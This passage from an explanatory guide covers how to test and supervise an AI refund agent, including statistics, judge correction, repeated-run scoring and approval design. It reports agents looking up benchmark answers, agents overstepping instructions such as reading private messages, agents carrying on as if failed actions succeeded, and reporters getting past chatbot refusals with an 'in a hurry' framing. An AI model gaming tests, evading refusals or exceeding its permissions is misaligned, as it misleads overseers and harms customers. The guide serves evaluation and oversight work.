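With p = 0.02 and n = 300, this becomes (0.0264 ± 0.0171) / 1.0128, or about 0.9% to 4.3%. At 2,000 requests a day, that means between 18 and 86 errors. If every error were a wrong refund, the retailer would lose about $2,800 to $12,900 a day. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.4% to 3.6%, which understates the worst plausible case.

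Halving the width of the range takes roughly four times as many cases. With 24 errors in 1,200 cases, the measured rate is still 2% and the range runs from 1.3% to 3.0%, or 27 to 59 errors a day. The extra cases take another 90 hours of supervisors' time, but the retailer needs them if it would launch the agent at 3% errors and not at 4%.

Severe errors are usually too rare to appear in a sample of this size. Suppose none of the 300 cases involved a severe error. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The retailer therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%, or 20 severe errors a day. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the true rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/n after n cases without an error. To show that severe errors affect fewer than one request in 1,000, the retailer would need to grade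 about 3,000 cases and find no severe errors.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If 40 of the 300 requests concern the same faulty batch of kettles, the agent will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The interval also accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled, not for errors in the answer key or for an agent that would decide the same request differently on a second run.

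### Correcting for an imperfect judge

When an automated judge does the grading, its own mistakes distort the rate. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. The judge's pass rate combines the correct outputs it rightly passes with the wrong ones it lets through:

observed pass rate = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

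Rearranging this gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true accuracy = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge that passes every correct output but misses half the errors has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.5. If the refund agent is right 94% of the time, the judge passes that 94% plus half of the remaining 6%, or 97% in total. The retailer would then expect 60 errors a day but get 120. The correction recovers the true figure: (0.97 + 0.5 − 1) / (1 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.47 / 0.5 = 0.94.

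A judge can also understate a good agent's accuracy. Suppose it catches 90% of errors but wrongly fails 5% of correct outputs, and the agent is right 98% of the time. On 2,000 requests, it flags 36 of the 40 errors and 98 correct outputs, so the measured accuracy is 93.3%. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low accuracy and understate high accuracy, and that its two error rates determine the accuracy at which overstatement turns into understatement.

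To use the correction, the retailer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from cases that the judge and people have both graded. The 300 graded cases contain only six errors. If the judge caught three of them, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. With an observed pass rate of 97% and perfect sensitivity, the corrected accuracy could then be anywhere from 84% to 96%, a range too wide to be much help.

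The retailer can collect more known errors, for instance from past audits. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the checking set has a different share of errors from live work, provided the judge is as likely to pass a right output, and as likely to pass a wrong one, in both. If the judge catches 50 of 100 known errors, the range narrows to about 93% to 95%, ignoring uncertainty in the pass rate.

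That proviso can fail when the agent changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a judge on one model's answers and apply the correction to another's. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is a standard measure of a judge's quality, and the smaller it is, the more it magnifies any error in the correction. For one judge on biology questions, it was 0.38 with one model's answers and only 0.09 with another's. In one comparison, reusing the correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. After a change of model, the retailer should have people grade a fresh set of cases before it relies on the judge to assess whether the agent improved.

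It may also be better to calculate the error rate from human grades alone, without a judge. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same number of human grades to measure a judge's accuracy and correct its results. By their formula, if an agent is right 98% of the time, correcting the judge's results gives a more precise estimate only if the judge is also right more than 98% of the time, assuming it recognises right and wrong outputs equally well. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' replies, was accurate enough for correction to give the more precise estimate, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

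A retailer that wants one trustworthy percentage should therefore have people grade a random sample. An automated judge is more useful for screening the work that nobody has time to read. If staff checked only the 134 decisions that the judge flagged out of the day's 2,000, they would find 36 of the 40 errors in under seven hours, whereas checking every decision would take 100.

### How a test can mislead

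A system can pass a well-run test and still fail with customers. Of the companies that test their systems, 61% told VentureBeat that this had happened to them. Sometimes the test itself was at fault. Tau-bench, one of the best-known tests of customer-service agents, includes 50 airline tasks in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. A 2025 review by Cuadron and others, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the models. The models also appeared better at judging their own chances of success, because the faulty key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong. To catch such errors in its own test, the retailer can have a supervisor review every case in which the agent and the key disagree, plus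 a sample of those in which they agree.

Test answers can also leak to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues mention agents that look up a benchmark's answers online. In a company, the answer is more likely to leak through the order record. If the retailer tests its agent on last year's requests and the record still shows that an employee refunded $60, the agent can copy that decision without applying the policy. It will then score far better in the test than on new requests, whose records don't yet contain a decision. The retailer has to restore each record to its state when the request arrived. It should also withhold some cases from the engineers, who would otherwise adjust the agent's instructions until it passed those cases.

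A test can be unrepresentative even if it uses real products and plausible questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a test by the broadcaster NPR, whose reporters asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for. All five declined at first. The reporters got around most refusals by adding that the user was "in a hurry", and four of the chatbots then listed candidates. OpenAI objected that the experiment did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT, which may well be true. The test showed that the refusals were easy to get around, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The retailer needs to test both deliberately awkward requests and ordinary ones, and should keep the awkward ones out of the sample from which it calculates the daily error rate.

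NPR also reported a dispute over which version of Claude had been tested. Innovating for the Public Good had put some of its voting questions to Claude through an API, the interface that software developers use, instead of the website. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards might therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website internally and found them comparable. Without the data from that comparison, an outsider can't tell how close Claude's error rate on the website would have been to the one in three found in the test.

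The retailer might well be right to test the API, since business agents commonly reach their models that way. But it would have to use the same instructions, tools, policy file and settings as the live agent. The surrounding systems would also have to behave realistically, because a simulated payment system that always replied at once would never have revealed Wednesday's double refund.

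## Measuring whether the system behaves the same way every time

A test that runs each request once can't show whether the agent would make the same decision on a second run. The six errors that supervisors found in 300 graded requests could have been on requests that the agent always gets wrong or on ones it usually gets right. The retailer has to run the same requests repeatedly to find out.

### Two agents with the same average

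Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks five times each, and both succeed on 80% of their attempts. The first agent solves the same 80 tasks every time and never solves the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, so it succeeds on all five attempts for only about 33 tasks (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Both agents have the same average accuracy, but a company can give employees the 20 tasks that the steady agent fails, just as the retailer could with gift-card orders. Erratic decisions are also unfair to customers. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two. If one customer gets the refund and another in the same circumstances doesn't, the airline's reputation suffers and it may be legally liable.

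Average scores have hidden this kind of variation in real tests. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on 32 coding scenarios. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed on some runs and failed on others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five repeats, but only 12 passed every time. The average hardly changed because some tasks went better on the repeats and others went worse.

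### Three ways to score repeated runs

pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at the same task. pass^k is the probability that it succeeds on all k attempts. If a tester runs a task n times and counts c successes, the standard estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The tester calculates the estimate for each task, then averages the estimates across all tasks.

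pass@k suits work in which a person or program can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer with good software tests can have an agent write five versions of a function and keep one that passes. The refund agent's first decision sends the money, so the retailer needs pass^k. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a large gap between pass@1, the ordinary success rate, and pass@k reveals solutions that the agent can produce but doesn't produce consistently. The gap does not predict how much further training would help.

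Rabanser and colleagues use a third score, outcome consistency. With p for the share of runs on which the agent succeeds at a task:

outcome consistency = the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the long run, the two agents would score as follows:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
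| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

By pass@5, the erratic agent looks almost perfect.

An agent that always fails also gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one type on each of three attempts. Its outcome consistency on those tasks would be 1, the highest possible score.

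All these estimates are rough when the number of runs is small. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds on 8 of 10 runs, and the formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%. The paper describes this as the chance that eight users in a row would all be satisfied, but if the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 17%. With ten runs of one task, the formula can only give a pass^8 of 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. A tester should therefore use many tasks, and preferably many more runs than k.

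Outcome consistency tends to come out too high when each task is run only a few times, because the results often agree by luck. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of its long-run value of 0.36. A company can estimate the long-run value by calculating 1 − 4p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1) for each task and averaging the results.

An early preprint of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues used a faulty formula for this metric. According to the researchers' website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula overstated the variation between runs, so every task with mixed results scored zero. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 uses the formula above, and its consistency scores aren't comparable with those in the preprint.

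### The four dimensions of reliability

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet work for AI agents, because nobody has defined what counts as a failure, what demands an agent will face or what conditions it will work under. They instead chose four concerns that recur in safety-critical industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

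| Dimension | Metric | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer sequence |
| | Resources | e to the power of −v, where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
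| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data and tool formats ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Rewording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate, among tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
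| | Brier score | 1 − mean of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity, among tasks with a violation |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, but an agent can have one without the other. Suppose the refund agent states 98% confidence on each of a day's 2,000 requests and gets 1,960 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff find the 40 errors. Another agent that states 60% confidence whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong would be poorly calibrated, but staff could find every error by checking the 40% cases.

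The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and Rabanser and colleagues use it alone to represent predictability. It is too generous to an agent that is nearly always right. The refund agent that states 98% every time has a Brier score of 0.98, even though its confidence is the same whether its decision is right or wrong. The retailer should therefore check discrimination separately.

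The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers calculate safety separately:

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

An agent that does the most severe kind of harm on 1% of tasks still scores 0.99 for safety. At 2,000 requests a day, it would do such harm 20 times, yet averaging in the 0.99 would probably raise its overall score. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere can't offset. Aviation regulators similarly set a separate target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

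Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for systems that act on the world or keep a memory. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and how long this takes. Governability is whether they can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time. Rabanser and colleagues leave out related properties, such as how quickly engineers can repair a system, because these depend more on the surrounding infrastructure than on the agent's behaviour. The retailer is responsible for both the infrastructure and the agent, so if two agents are equally consistent, it should prefer the one whose payments it can recall.

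### What happened when researchers tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 tau-bench airline tasks with verified answers and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice for models that allowed it. Runs can still differ, for instance because a busy server groups and rounds its calculations differently.

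GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each task in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments typical of real messages. The researchers also renamed data fields, changed date formats and injected faults into 20% of tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. This is partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, had little room to rise. Every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness in Princeton's table of averages for the two benchmarks. Consistency had more room to rise, but no agent scored above 0.84.

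Agents with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 83.1% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.77, and another with 80.8% accuracy and a consistency of 0.65. The test had only 26 tasks, so a few of them could account for much of that gap. Agents generally used the same types of action from run to run but varied their order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

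Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more than technical faults did. Some agents kept 96% of their normal accuracy when the wording changed, while others kept only 76%. The losses were mostly on GAIA. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, where an agent has fewer possible actions. The work of the retailer's refund agent is closer to tau-bench, which is mildly encouraging.

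Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults, but the test was gentler than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten would then reach the agent as a lasting failure, or about 2% of all calls. The pseudocode also never carries out a call that ends in failure. In Wednesday's double refund, the payment went through and only the reply was late, so an agent could score 1 in the Princeton test and still pay that customer twice.

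Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although agents remained overconfident on tau-bench. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, improved less. Averaged over both benchmarks, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For most models on tau-bench, setting aside the low-confidence tasks raised accuracy on the rest no more than setting aside random tasks would have. A company that plans to use an agent's confidence to decide which work an employee checks has to test the agent's discrimination first.

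Recent models also broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare, although incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common kind.

### Objections to the framework

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of what companies ask agents to do. According to a review of the preprint on PREreview, a website for open reviews of research, neither benchmark represents fields such as health care or law, where failures differ and the requirements are stricter. The Princeton results support this objection, because the same agent's scores often differed considerably between the two benchmarks. The results are better evidence that companies should measure reliability than evidence of which model will be reliable for their own work.

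The researchers also used only one agent set-up for each benchmark. With different scaffolding, the same model might retry more sensibly or check its work before acting. Pan and colleagues cite experiments that injected faults into agents' web traffic and showed that reliability depended on both the model and the software around it. The retailer can largely avoid this problem by testing the complete agent it intends to use.

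A program decided whether an agent had succeeded by comparing the final database or answer with the correct one. GPT-4o judged only rule violations and their severity, so the safety findings, including the one about incorrect refunds, depend on its judgement. The reviewer on PREreview objects that nobody has established how reliably such a judge assesses harm. The reviewer also doubts that an agent's own statement of confidence is a good measure of uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of closed models usually can't see the internal probabilities that better methods need.

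The review also criticises the equal weights in the overall score, since a bank would care more about rule violations than about varying costs. Rabanser and colleagues accept that companies may choose other weights or drop a metric. Someone who uses an AI model to brainstorm, for example, wants different answers each time. The retailer doesn't need a combined score, because it can set a minimum for each metric that matters to it.

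A more fundamental objection is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for a model that never makes mistakes, and argue that current models are far from that. The objection is somewhat stronger than their reply suggests, because an agent with average accuracy a can't have a long-run outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy but 0.92 at 98%, so outcome consistency barely distinguishes between very accurate agents.

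The difference between steady and erratic agents still matters at 98% accuracy. If the refund agent always fails on the same 2% of requests, its pass^20 is 98%. If it instead has a 2% chance of failing on any request, its pass^20 is only 67%. Either way, the retailer gets 40 errors a day. For an accurate agent, pass^k with a large k is therefore more informative than outcome consistency.

### Results on newer models

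Models released since the Princeton study still show a gap between occasional and consistent success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, including refunds, insurance claims and hotel bookings. Each agent attempted every task 20 times, with all records reset before each attempt. Programs checked whether the final database was correct and whether the agent had changed anything it shouldn't have.

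Claude Opus 5 had the highest average accuracy, 66.5%, and succeeded on all 20 attempts at 47.5% of the tasks (its pass^20). If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row, so it resembles the steady agent more than the erratic one. Kimi-K3 is much more erratic, with an average accuracy of 57.4% but a pass^20 of only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on accuracy and second on pass^20.

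A retailer comparing only average accuracy could easily have chosen the wrong model. On the retail tasks, Kimi-K3 averaged 82.2% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 80.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. On pass^20 over all the tasks, Claude Opus 5 led by 30 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts by type. On average, 80% involved trouble with tools, meaning that the agent did not recover from an error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition, and sometimes carried on as if the action had succeeded. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra the share was about 97%. This category also includes errors that the agent caused itself, such as looking up the wrong order, which repeating the same call doesn't fix. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the near-perfect robustness to faults in the Princeton study.

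In this test, as in tau-bench, an AI model plays the customer and may answer a follow-up question differently on each attempt, so not all of the variation comes from the agent. Real customers vary too, but a company that wants to measure the agent alone should keep the customer's replies fixed where it can.

### A test plan for the refund agent

The retailer already has graded requests with an answer key, so a program can check the decision, the amount and the number of payments on each run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and reporting each metric separately. The following plan does both, using 100 requests drawn at random from the graded set. The retailer can repeat it with 100 gift-card orders, because the random sample will include few of them.

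| Test | Runs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged requests | 100 requests, 20 runs each | At least 95 requests right on all 20 runs |
| Rewording | 100 requests in 5 new wordings | At least 95 requests right in all 5 wordings |
| Changed formats | 100 requests in 5 new data formats | At least 95 requests right in all 5 formats |
| General faults | 100 requests, 5 runs each, with 20% of tool calls failing | At least 95 requests right or passed to an employee on all 5 runs, and no email announcing a refund that the agent hasn't paid |
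| Lost payment replies | 300 different refunds that the policy allows, 1 run each | No double refunds |

Twenty runs are more likely than five to catch an occasional fault. An agent that mishandles a request 10% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without an error, compared with 59% for five. If the steady agent and the erratic one are both 98% accurate, the steady agent would get about 98 requests right on all 20 runs and the erratic agent about 67, so the pass mark of 95 separates them. The retailer has to restore the order and payment records before each run, or the agent may find the refund from the previous run and refuse to pay again.

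The rewordings should include an angry version of each message, because Tuesday's customer lost a refund after writing angrily. An employee should check that every rewording keeps the facts, since "it arrived broken" and "it broke" may require different decisions under the policy. Dates deserve the most attention among the changed formats, because an agent that misreads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April can put an order on the wrong side of the 30-day limit.

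For the general faults, the injecting software shouldn't retry for the agent, so that the agent's scaffolding has to handle them. The test of lost payment replies recreates Wednesday's fault by having the simulated payment system make the payment but not reply. Even if the agent passes, its true rate of double refunds could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. If the real payment system loses 20 replies a day, that is at most about one double refund every five days.

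The agent should fail if it pays a stranger on any of the 3,800 runs, whatever its other results. The retailer can also ask for the agent's confidence after each run and calculate its discrimination, but it needs a pass mark for discrimination only if it plans to use the confidence scores. Even at 50 cents a run, the whole plan costs $1,900, less than the retailer loses in a day when 1% of requests end in a wrong refund, so it can afford to repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes.

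If the agent misses a pass mark, the retailer should look at which requests failed before rejecting the agent. Suppose the agent decides 12 of the 100 unchanged requests differently from run to run, and 10 of them are close to the 30-day limit. The retailer can have an ordinary program count the days and then rerun the test. If the 12 requests have nothing in common, there is no such simple fix, and trying a different model may be cheaper than having employees check every refund.

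## Deciding what the system may do without a person's approval

Once the retailer knows how often the refund agent is wrong, it has to decide what the agent may do alone. For each action, it can let the agent proceed without asking, require an employee's approval first, or block the action entirely. Approval is expensive at 2,000 requests a day, so the retailer should require it only where it prevents more loss than it costs.

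### When a review pays for itself

A review before payment saves money if:

error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error > cost of the review

Suppose the agent gets 2% of requests wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and each error costs $150. The average review prevents a loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $150 = $1.80. Three minutes of an employee's time at $24 an hour costs $1.20, so reviewing saves money. Over a day, the retailer spends $2,400 on reviews and avoids $3,600 in losses. Reviewing breaks even when reviewers catch 40% of errors. If tired reviewers catch only 30%, the average review prevents a loss of $0.90, and the retailer loses $600 a day by reviewing.

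The error rate is uncertain too. With six errors in 300 graded cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.3%, so a review could be worth between $0.81 and $3.87. If 1,200 graded cases showed the same 2% error rate, the value of a review would narrow to between $1.17 and $2.70, which is nearly enough to decide whether it is worth its cost.

Reviewers also stop some correct decisions. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tests an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, a refund review would prevent an average loss of $1.32. If each false alarm cost the retailer $5 in delay and rechecking, false alarms would cost about $0.49 per review on average. The remaining $0.83 would no longer cover the cost of the review.

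Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar rule for a worker who can choose how long to check. The longer the worker looks, the likelier they are to find an error, but each extra minute helps less. Checking stops paying below this error rate:

average time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with when missed, the error-rate threshold is about 0.85%. By the rule of three, a company needs about 350 checked cases without an error to show that a system is below this threshold. For the refund agent, with a 60% catch rate, the threshold is 1.3% and the company needs about 225 cases. An agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time has only a one-in-three chance of completing those cases without an error, so the retailer may prefer a larger sample that allows a few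 errors.

In Lijo's model, trusting a system too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are discovered. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was given an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

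### Errors too costly for an average

If one request in 100,000 leads the agent to send $50,000 to a stranger, the average loss is $0.50 per request. A reviewer who catches 60% of such errors saves $0.30 per request, so by the formula the retailer shouldn't review requests. But without review, the retailer would make such a payment about every 50 days.

The formula is a poor guide here because the retailer can't know the error rate. By the rule of three, it would need about 300,000 cases without such a payment to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. The 60% catch rate is also doubtful. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites research by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who found that even trained airport screeners miss rare targets. A company may also be unable to absorb a $50,000 loss in one afternoon, even if it can handle 333 wrong refunds of $150 over several weeks.

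A hard limit works better. If the payment system rejects any refund larger than the amount the customer paid, the agent can't refund $50,000 for a kettle, no matter how often it makes mistakes or how tired the staff are.

### How well people review

Reviewers who see an automated proposal tend to agree with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists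 and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could consult a chatbot while reasoning. Participants who opened the chat followed over 90% of its correct advice and about 80% of its wrong advice, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. A refund reviewer who accepted 80% of the agent's errors would prevent only $0.60 in losses per review.

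Reviewers may also pay less attention as requests pile up, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they read plans more closely.

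Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with a refusal rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each refund review would prevent an average loss of $0.41 if reviewers caught 13.6% of faulty refunds, but only $0.15 if they caught 5%.

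The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee handling the company's money. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

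In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people blocked more of an AI assistant's excessive actions when they decided on every action than when they first set standing rules. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the seven. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. They felt about as much in control as the other participants.

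Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approvals defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

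Even an attentive reviewer needs the right information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the software to approve everything. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that several permitted actions can together produce a result the user has forbidden. In the paper's test, reviewers understood the situation better and decided faster with a screen showing the combined consequence than with a log of the same evidence. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, though the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

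An employee who sees only "Refund $60?" will probably approve the second refund for Wednesday's kettle. The retailer's approval screen should therefore show that the payment would bring total refunds to $120 on a $60 order. It should also show the delivery date and the relevant policy clause, taken directly from the company's records rather than the agent's summary.

The retailer can measure its own catch rate by planting wrong proposals among the real ones, while software blocks payment of any planted refund. If staff catch 30 of 50 over several weeks, the true rate is plausibly between 46% and 72%, above the 40% that review needs to break even. Testing everyone on a Monday morning would overstate the catch rate.

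### Choosing which requests an employee sees

The retailer can apply the review formula separately to each kind of request. In the retailer's test, the agent was wrong on 8% of gift-card requests and 1.3% of other requests. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, reviewing a gift-card request prevents an average loss of $7.20. Reviewing any other request prevents about $1.20, roughly what the review costs. The retailer could review only the 100 gift-card requests it receives each day, spending $120 to avoid $720 in losses.

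The amount matters because it affects the cost of an error. If 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, review saves money only if an error would cost more than $100.

The agent's stated confidence can also help, provided its low-confidence decisions are wrong more often. If the least confident tenth of decisions contains half the errors, those decisions have a 10% error rate, and reviewing one prevents a loss of $9 on average.

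An error also costs less when it is easy to reverse. The retailer can cancel unused store credit much more easily than it can recover a bank transfer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible, which is few enough that many companies could have a person approve each one. The refund agent is an exception because it emails the customer about every request, and Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The retailer therefore also has to consider the refund amount and the error rate.

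*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to combine such rules. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. The retailer's version might look like this:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Refunding more in total than the customer paid; editing the refund policy or the agent's own permissions | Software blocks it |
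| Refunding up to $100 on an order without a gift card, within 30 days of delivery | The agent acts alone |
| Any other refund | An employee approves it first |

The order matters. If the software applied the second rule first, it would allow the duplicate $60 refund.

Telling reviewers where to look within a case can save more than choosing the right cases. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviews of US food benefits before states pay them. A statistical risk score can pick out cases that are likely to contain an error, but the reviewer still has to find it. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes ten minutes to check each part of a case and finds the error half the time, and that an AI system that flags a specific discrepancy cuts the check to five minutes and raises the success rate to 80%. In the simulation, review based on risk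 scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined scores with flags.

Those catch rates are assumptions, and AI's ability to find such errors is largely unproven. Flags also can't reveal income that an applicant never reported. The retailer could still try the idea cheaply. If a note such as "delivered 31 days ago" cut a review from three minutes to one, the cost per review would fall to $0.40, and reviews would save more than they cost even at a 15% catch rate.

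### Widening the agent's authority in stages

A new agent should first run alongside the staff, receiving real requests and recording what it would do, but without permission to make payments or send emails. As in the accuracy test, employees decide each case without seeing the agent's decision.

Next, the agent proposes actions and an employee approves or rejects them. The approval rate overstates the agent's accuracy because employees accept some of its errors. The retailer should keep planting errors and have supervisors grade a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposals.

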